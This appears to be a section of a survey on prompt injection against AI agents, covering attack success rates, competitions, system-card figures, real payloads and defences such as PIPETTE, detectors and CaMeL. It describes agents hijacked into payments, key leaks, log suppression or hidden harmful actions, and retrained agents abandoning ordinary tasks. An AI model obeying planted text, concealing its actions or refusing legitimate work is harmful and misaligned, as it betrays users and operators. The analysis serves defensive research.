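Usefulness and security need separate scores because a model that struggles with ordinary tasks will also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions. Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed three-quarters of the users' tasks. Claude 3 Opus is a better example of resistance because it was about as useful as GPT-4o and much harder to hijack. The paper's introduction gives an attack success rate of under 25% against the best agents, but the rates in its full results are 33.9% and 47.7% for the two most useful ones.

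The wording of the planted text mattered a lot. Against GPT-4o, a command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded in 5.4% of cases. A message that posed as the user and asked the model to first do another task succeeded in 47.7%. Choosing the best of four texts for each case raised the success rate to 57.6%. Using the wrong name for the user or the model cut the success rate roughly in half.

The attacker's goal mattered too. Attacks in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, succeeded 92% of the time. One travel attack never succeeded because it required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one. An average over all 629 cases therefore depends heavily on which goals the designers included.

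*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. Adding tasks doesn't keep the attacks from becoming outdated, because developers can train a model to resist published ones. AgentDojo's creators intended other researchers to keep adding new attacks. Competitions produce new attacks on a larger scale by paying people to invent them.

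### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, for prizes worth $171,800. Of their about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 made an agent break its rules. Every model failed in every setting at least once.

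Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper's overall rate is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. Both figures are valid, but comparing one competition's rate per session with another's rate per attempt would be misleading.

Indirect prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the results fit Greshake and colleagues' early finding that Bing Chat followed jailbreaks on web pages that it rejected when they came from users.

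Gray Swan then made a benchmark called ART from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of settings with one attack per setting, and most came close to 100% with ten. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results are closer to what an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks could achieve than to what a beginner could.

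A later competition, the one CAISI reported on, tested only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The competition covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer, whereas AgentDojo covers only tool-calling agents. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

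In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The second condition lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in about 53% of those. For Opus 4.5, the second figure was only 23.7%, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. That 2% is the more relevant figure for someone worried about the action itself.

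Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually has neither advantage. But the rates are not an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could do, because they include failed attempts by beginners and people's first drafts, while a real attacker can choose to plant only the version that works. When the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model.

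Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against all the models kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace. The researchers switched off reasoning for most models to make the comparison fairer. This may have raised some attack success rates, since Kimi K2 resisted the rerun attacks slightly better with reasoning on. Several of the researchers worked for companies whose models were tested, although the platform hid the models' names from participants.

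Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bounty programme in which people attack the agent software that companies use. That should give a better idea of the risk to customers, because the products include safeguards that a test of the model alone leaves out.

### Rates in developers' system cards

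Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models and the results of their safety tests, contain the most detailed injection results and show how much the success rate of attacks depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the model failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% chance on each would have produced 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower because, as with jailbreaks, some targets fail after a few attempts and others withstand many.

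Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with an automated adaptive attacker. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) gives the results without safeguards, and SuperAlign adds the results with them.

| Agent | Safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding | On | 200 | 0% |
| Computer use | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Computer use | On | 200 | 57.1% |

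These percentages exactly match a sample of 14 scenarios, with 11 hijacked when the safeguards were off and eight when they were on. If that was the sample, the safeguards reduced the number of hijacked scenarios by only three. WorkOS attributes the gap between coding and computer use to the actions available to the agent, but the two kinds of agent also read different material and do different tasks, so the results cannot isolate that cause. The gap still shows that a single attack success rate for a whole model would be almost meaningless.

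Anthropic tests browser agents separately, with an attacker that it says tries and combines many techniques already known to work. AgentShield reports in *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had a hijack rate of 31.5% without safeguards against an adaptive attacker in 129 web environments kept out of its training. This is probably a share of attempts, because no whole number of environments out of 129 gives 31.5%.

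The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on the next model, Opus 5, had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios. The article describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so the 0% may include the product's safeguards, while the 31.5% does not. The drop may therefore not be due entirely to the model. Even if each scenario were a single independent trial, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

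The Decoder also gives a like-for-like comparison from a broader Gray Swan test, in which the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is good evidence of progress on those attacks, but progress on new ones is less certain because Gray Swan shares competition data with developers, who can use it to make their models more resistant. Grading can also be wrong, and *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the company, reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic had to correct grading problems in the ART benchmark.

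Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison of coding and computer-use agents. A model can therefore get better at resisting injected instructions without getting better at refusing harmful users. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, according to its *Announcements*.

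Other developers have published much less. VentureBeat compared the main companies' safety documents in June 2026:

| Developer and model | Injection test in its safety document | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services | No, a single score |
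| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | No |

OpenAI's single score for known attacks is not comparable with Anthropic's results for adaptive ones, even if it looks better. Google's silence is not evidence of safety or danger. The competitions offer a fairer comparison because they test different companies' models in the same scenarios, but their published results cover older models. Researchers also have difficulty comparing studies of agents. Baek and colleagues list inconsistent measures and a shortage of adaptive tests among the main obstacles.

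### From a success rate to a user's risk

All these rates assume that somebody is attacking. Most documents an agent reads contain no attack, so the risk to a user also depends on how common hostile text is. Let h be the share of documents that are hostile and s the chance that a hostile document hijacks the agent. An agent that reads n documents then has a chance of at least one hijack of

1 − (1 − hs)^n,

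if the documents are independent. Suppose that one untrusted document in a thousand leads to a hijack, so that hs = 0.001. For an agent that reads 500 of them, the chance is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

That is a pessimistic assumption for a resistant model. With s at 0.5%, the competition rate for Opus 4.5, one document in five would have to be hostile for that assumption to hold. If only one in a thousand were hostile, the chance of a hijack over 500 documents would be about 0.25%. With s at 8.5%, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be about 4%. A company with thousands of agents would still see hijacks regularly.

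Real documents are unlikely to be independent, because hostile ones cluster. Suppose a tenth of agents work with sources where one document in a hundred leads to a hijack, and the rest never meet one. The average is still one in a thousand, but only about 10% of agents are hijacked at least once, instead of the 39% expected under independence. Nearly every agent in the exposed tenth is hijacked, about five times on average. Assuming independence would therefore overestimate how many agents are hijacked and underestimate how often it happens to each of them.

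An attack that works on one agent also often works on others. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A company may therefore have no hijacks for months and then hundreds in a day, if 1,000 of its agents read the same poisoned page.

Other kinds of dependence raise the risk for a single agent. A first hijack can leave instructions in the agent's memory, which makes later hijacks more likely. An attacker targeting a particular victim can also write text that the agent is sure to retrieve, in which case a rate averaged over ordinary documents no longer applies.

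### Attempts in real use

Nobody has a reliable figure for h, but people do plant hostile instructions outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples from the web that the security company Forcepoint reported in April 2026. One of the milder examples told models not to answer questions about the page, and another told them to credit a particular person and recommend him as a consultant. Others were meant to make an agent delete files, reveal a secret access key or send $5,000 through PayPal.

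Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani argues that the payment instructions were meant for immediate use, since they gave an exact amount, a link and every step. These details are reasonable evidence of the writer's intent, but they don't show that any agent paid. A payment would have required an agent with saved payment details to visit the page and follow the instructions, and a payment system that did not ask the user to confirm. Infosecurity Magazine reports no victim of any of the ten.

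The examples also look crude. They commonly included stock phrases telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, the approach that worked on GPT-4o only 5.4% of the time in AgentDojo. But stock phrases are the easiest to find, and a search for them would miss an attack like the EchoLeak email, which read as an ordinary message to an employee. Ten examples also do not show how common hostile pages are.

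Criminals may be becoming more organised. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Such tools could make attacks easier and give better-written injections to people who could not write their own. But tools still in development are a step further from harming anyone than a hostile page already on the web.

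Most hostile pages may never reach an agent that obeys them, so counting pages can greatly overstate the harm. Counting known victims can understate it, because users often see only the agent's final reply, and the competition showed that an agent can do what an attacker wants while giving an ordinary-looking answer. Finding victims would require matching records of what agents read and did to losses that users may not yet have noticed.

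## Defences for agents and what they cost

Li and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can't affect a classifier that reads only a chat model's replies, unless the attacker makes the chat model repeat one in its reply. With an agent, reading only the output becomes a weakness, because a card number looks the same whether it goes to a real shop or a fake one. A defence for agents has to check at least one of three things: what the user asked for, where an instruction came from, or where the data is going.

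Refusing is also a poor solution for an agent. Refusing a harmful request is enough for a chat model, but an agent that finds planted instructions in an email usually still needs the rest of the email. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many of the user's tasks an agent completes as well as how often attackers hijack it, as AgentDojo does.

### Training a model to ignore planted text

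In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, the ranking of sources that role tags are meant to convey. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the more privileged source.

SecAlign, a method from 2025, uses preference training. For an input x that contains planted instructions, developers prepare one reply y⁺ that does the user's task and another, y⁻, that obeys the attacker. Training then widens the gap

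log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

so the model becomes more likely to do the task and less likely to obey the planted text. Meta-SecAlign applies the same idea to agents.

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign use training attacks written by hand or from templates. Companies now commonly use automated attackers to find more, and He and colleagues cite accounts of this from Google and OpenAI. One might expect a program that finds more successful attacks to produce a better defence.

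The researchers tested this with two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write planted instructions. They ran both programs against two small open models in 560 practice cases and saved every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by having them imitate recordings of good behaviour. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the highest of the three hijack rates. Its last column covers a third collection, from the team's own program, PIPETTE.

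| Model | Retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the evidence is limited. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the largest gap is 19 hijacked cases against 11, and that the team had picked 40 cases in which simple attacks already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. The other three comparisons differ by one or two cases. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons hardly test whether a larger collection helps.

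He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on an attack's wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) raises the same concern, that an attacker with one good trick can achieve a high success rate while teaching the defender to recognise only one pattern.

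PIPETTE rewards new techniques directly. A language model sorts the successful attacks by technique, and each new attack earns an extra reward of

s · (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how fully the known techniques explain it. A reworded version of an old trick has an E close to 1 and earns almost nothing. PIPETTE's collections were the largest of all, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and they gave the best defence in every row of the table. Size is therefore not harmful in itself. But nobody has checked E against human judgements, and the researchers do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the differences.

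### Keeping a retrained agent useful

Retraining can make an agent too cautious. Llama completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before retraining and 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Reinforcement learning lowered the completion rate less, but it usually gives a whole run a single score. An agent that ignores the planted text and then gives up gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the score does not show which part of the run went wrong.

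PIPETTE's retraining adds a score for each token y that the agent writes after reading planted text:

r(y) = log [p(y | told to ignore the planted text) / p(y | told to obey it)].

The score is positive when the instruction to ignore the attack makes the token more likely. The developer can calculate it during training because they know which text is planted. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, adding the token score raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 60.8% to 65.0%, compared with 61.9% for the original model.

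The next table compares the complete method with other trained defences. The fixed attacks are five standard ones, with results averaged over 420 cases for each. The persistent attack is a search program that rewrote its text up to 248 times for each of the 40 difficult cases used earlier.

| Model | Training against injections | Hijacked by fixed attacks | Hijacked by the persistent attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
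|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 47.3% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

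Meta-SecAlign almost eliminated hijacks by fixed attacks, but Llama completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with it, and the persistent attacker still succeeded in five cases, down from seven. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with an instruction hierarchy, did badly against both kinds of attack. The study had no version of that model without the hierarchy, so its results don't show how much the hierarchy helped.

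PIPETTE's results are much better, but a more capable attacker would probably do more damage. The persistent attacker ran on a small model with 4 billion weights and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Attackers defeated Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, compared with 12.5% in the PIPETTE study. The two studies differ in more than the attacker, but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat 10% as an upper limit.

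### Detectors that discard what they flag

A detector checks each document or tool result for planted instructions before the agent's model reads it. If it flags something, the software usually discards the whole document or result. He et al. tested several detectors and similar safeguards on Qwen3-4B against the five fixed attacks.

| Safeguard | Hijacked | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
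|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |

PIGuard reduced hijacks by 90% and did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks with PIGuard than with no safeguard. If the planted text is in an email about a meeting, the detector discards the meeting time too, so an attacker who can't steal anything can still stop the agent from reading the message.

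PromptGuard is the most extreme example of this trade-off. Against an attack that imitates role tags, it cut hijacks from 46.2% to 0.2%, but it also roughly halved the share of tasks completed, from 31.9% to 16.2%. It stopped every attack of two simple types, but attackers who imitated the format of tool instructions still hijacked the agent 31.2% of the time.

The detectors reduced task completion more on Llama, where PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 40.2% to between 32.0% and 35.1%. Some safeguards also slow the agent down. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and looks for actions that appear in both runs, since these probably came from planted text. This took two to three and a half times as long as running the agent alone, and DataSentinel took about ten times as long on office tasks.

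Repeating the user's request adds the least overhead of any safeguard in the table and is the only one that raised the number of tasks completed under attack, but it still allowed half the hijacks. All these figures come from attacks that were not tailored to the safeguard. *AutoPI* cites a study in which attackers with access to the model's weights got past each of eight agent defences more than half the time.

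### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted source of code, so that other software checks its output before anything runs.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. Natanzi and Tang list it among the main controls for agents that use tools, along with human approval, action logs and sandboxes (closed environments where a program can do little damage).

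In October 2026, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described to the French technology site Clubic a case that shows why permissions matter. A company had agents search its security logs for signs of an attack. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent followed it, and their attack went unrecorded. An agent that looks for suspicious entries does not need permission to control what the system records. Merveille did not name the company, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

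Li and colleagues recommend giving the agent a list of approved websites and requiring the user's confirmation before it opens any other site or downloads a file. Reddit would almost certainly be on such a list, so Computer Use would still have reached their Reddit post, but the list would have stopped it when the post sent it to the researchers' own site. The drawback is that the agent has to interrupt its user before buying from an unfamiliar shop.

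Frequent requests also make confirmation less effective, because people start approving them without reading them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest asking less often. An agent could read a calendar freely, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file on the basis of untrusted text, and need stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. They did not test this on users. An email assistant would still interrupt often, since sending email is most of what it does.

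Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a proposal by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations to restrict agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider the added security worth the loss of usefulness.

### CaMeL on an email task

The best-known design of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced in 2025. It separates planning from reading. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

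1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it.
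4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels on everything the email tool is about to use. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user or block the message.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the second model cannot forward anything. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the email cannot add one.

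The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this gap in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, which had no labels. If the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document, that design would have sent it to the attacker. CaMeL's labels and policies prevent this unless the user approves the attacker's address when the interpreter prompts them. CaMeL's name comes from "capabilities", and its labels serve a similar purpose to the tokens that Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler, because they tie each action to the data it may use.

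Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original study, but they don't report how many the same model completed without CaMeL. He et al. make that comparison for two small models.

| Model | Defence | Hijacked by fixed attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
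| Qwen3-4B | CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CaMeL | 1.3% | 28.0% | 41.2% |

CaMeL reduced task completion little or not at all without an attack, and by five to seven percentage points under attack. Its hijack rates were low but not zero, even though the design is meant to provide guarantees. He and colleagues do not explain the remaining hijacks, but planted text may have changed a value inside an action the plan already allowed. PIPETTE had lower hijack rates and completed more tasks under attack on both models, but its protection is only statistical, and this comparison used fixed attacks. CaMeL's control over the plan, by contrast, does not depend on how cleverly the attacker writes.

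CaMeL also has drawbacks that AgentDojo does not measure. It needs two models, and Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. The second model can be small, though, and Willison notes that it could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private emails away from the company that supplies the planning model. The bigger burden is writing a policy for every tool and keeping it up to date.

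### What a fixed plan does not prevent

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from their manager says, the steps are in the email, which is untrusted text the planning model must not read.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against a malicious user or one tricked into pasting a hostile prompt. Hong and colleagues add that it depends on correct policies, and that permitted data transfers may be harmful in combination. An attacker can also use a side channel, a signal that reveals information indirectly. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program requests a web page a number of times equal to a secret number. None of the requests contains the number, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting them.

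Planted text can also mislead the user. If the second model summarises a hostile document, the summary may contain false claims or an instruction that the user then follows, and labels do not make the text accurate.

Another weakness is that CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after a long investigation. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and returns any violation to the planning model for repair. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring every open incident to be closed eventually. Because it simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

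Agents that operate a computer screen are the hardest case because they ordinarily look at the screen after every click, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole plan without seeing it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made this work by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models and improved some smaller open models by up to 19%.

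An attacker can't add a step to these plans but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen returned the notice's position as the place to click. The click took the agent to the attacker's site, even though the plan ran as written.

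CaMeL's policies are little help here. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen may close a notice, delete a file or submit a card number. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out and tried other checks, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's code or asking another model. They also built attacks to get past each check.

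### Better models or tighter systems

Progress in training supports the view that models will become reliable enough to protect themselves. Claude Opus 5 resisted Gray Swan's attacks better than Opus 4.8, and PIPETTE suggests that smaller models can also improve without losing much usefulness. A reliable model would be much more convenient than CaMeL, because nobody would have to write policies and the agent could change its plan as it worked.

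Security specialists mostly take the opposite view. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers to plan for a hijacked model. Specialists from five security companies told Clubic in October 2026 that no model is infallible and that companies have to build security around the model. One of them, Eric Bohec of Nomios, said that nobody will be able to fix the flaw permanently.

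Merveille supported this view with figures from Lakera, a Check Point subsidiary that sent about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models. Of these requests, 8.3% succeeded against the most resistant model, Grok 4.7, and 62% against the least resistant. The requests included attempts to extract hidden instructions and to make a model break its rules, so the figures don't measure how often agents are hijacked. All five companies also have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

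A better argument for their position is that attackers can try repeatedly. If a well-trained model obeys one planted email in 200, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails will almost certainly succeed at least once. A rule that stops the agent from sending private files to unknown addresses is equally effective however many emails the attacker sends.

Rules have this advantage only where someone can write them in advance. Payments above a certain amount, outgoing email and file deletion are fairly easy to cover, and they account for much of the serious harm an agent can do. Outside limits on these actions are well justified even if models keep improving, since a limit has little downside when the model behaves well.

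An agent is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest trainers from any shop. No list of approved shops will include every honest one, and a label showing that an address came from the web doesn't establish that the shop is real. The system has to ask the user, who may not know either, or rely on the model's judgement.
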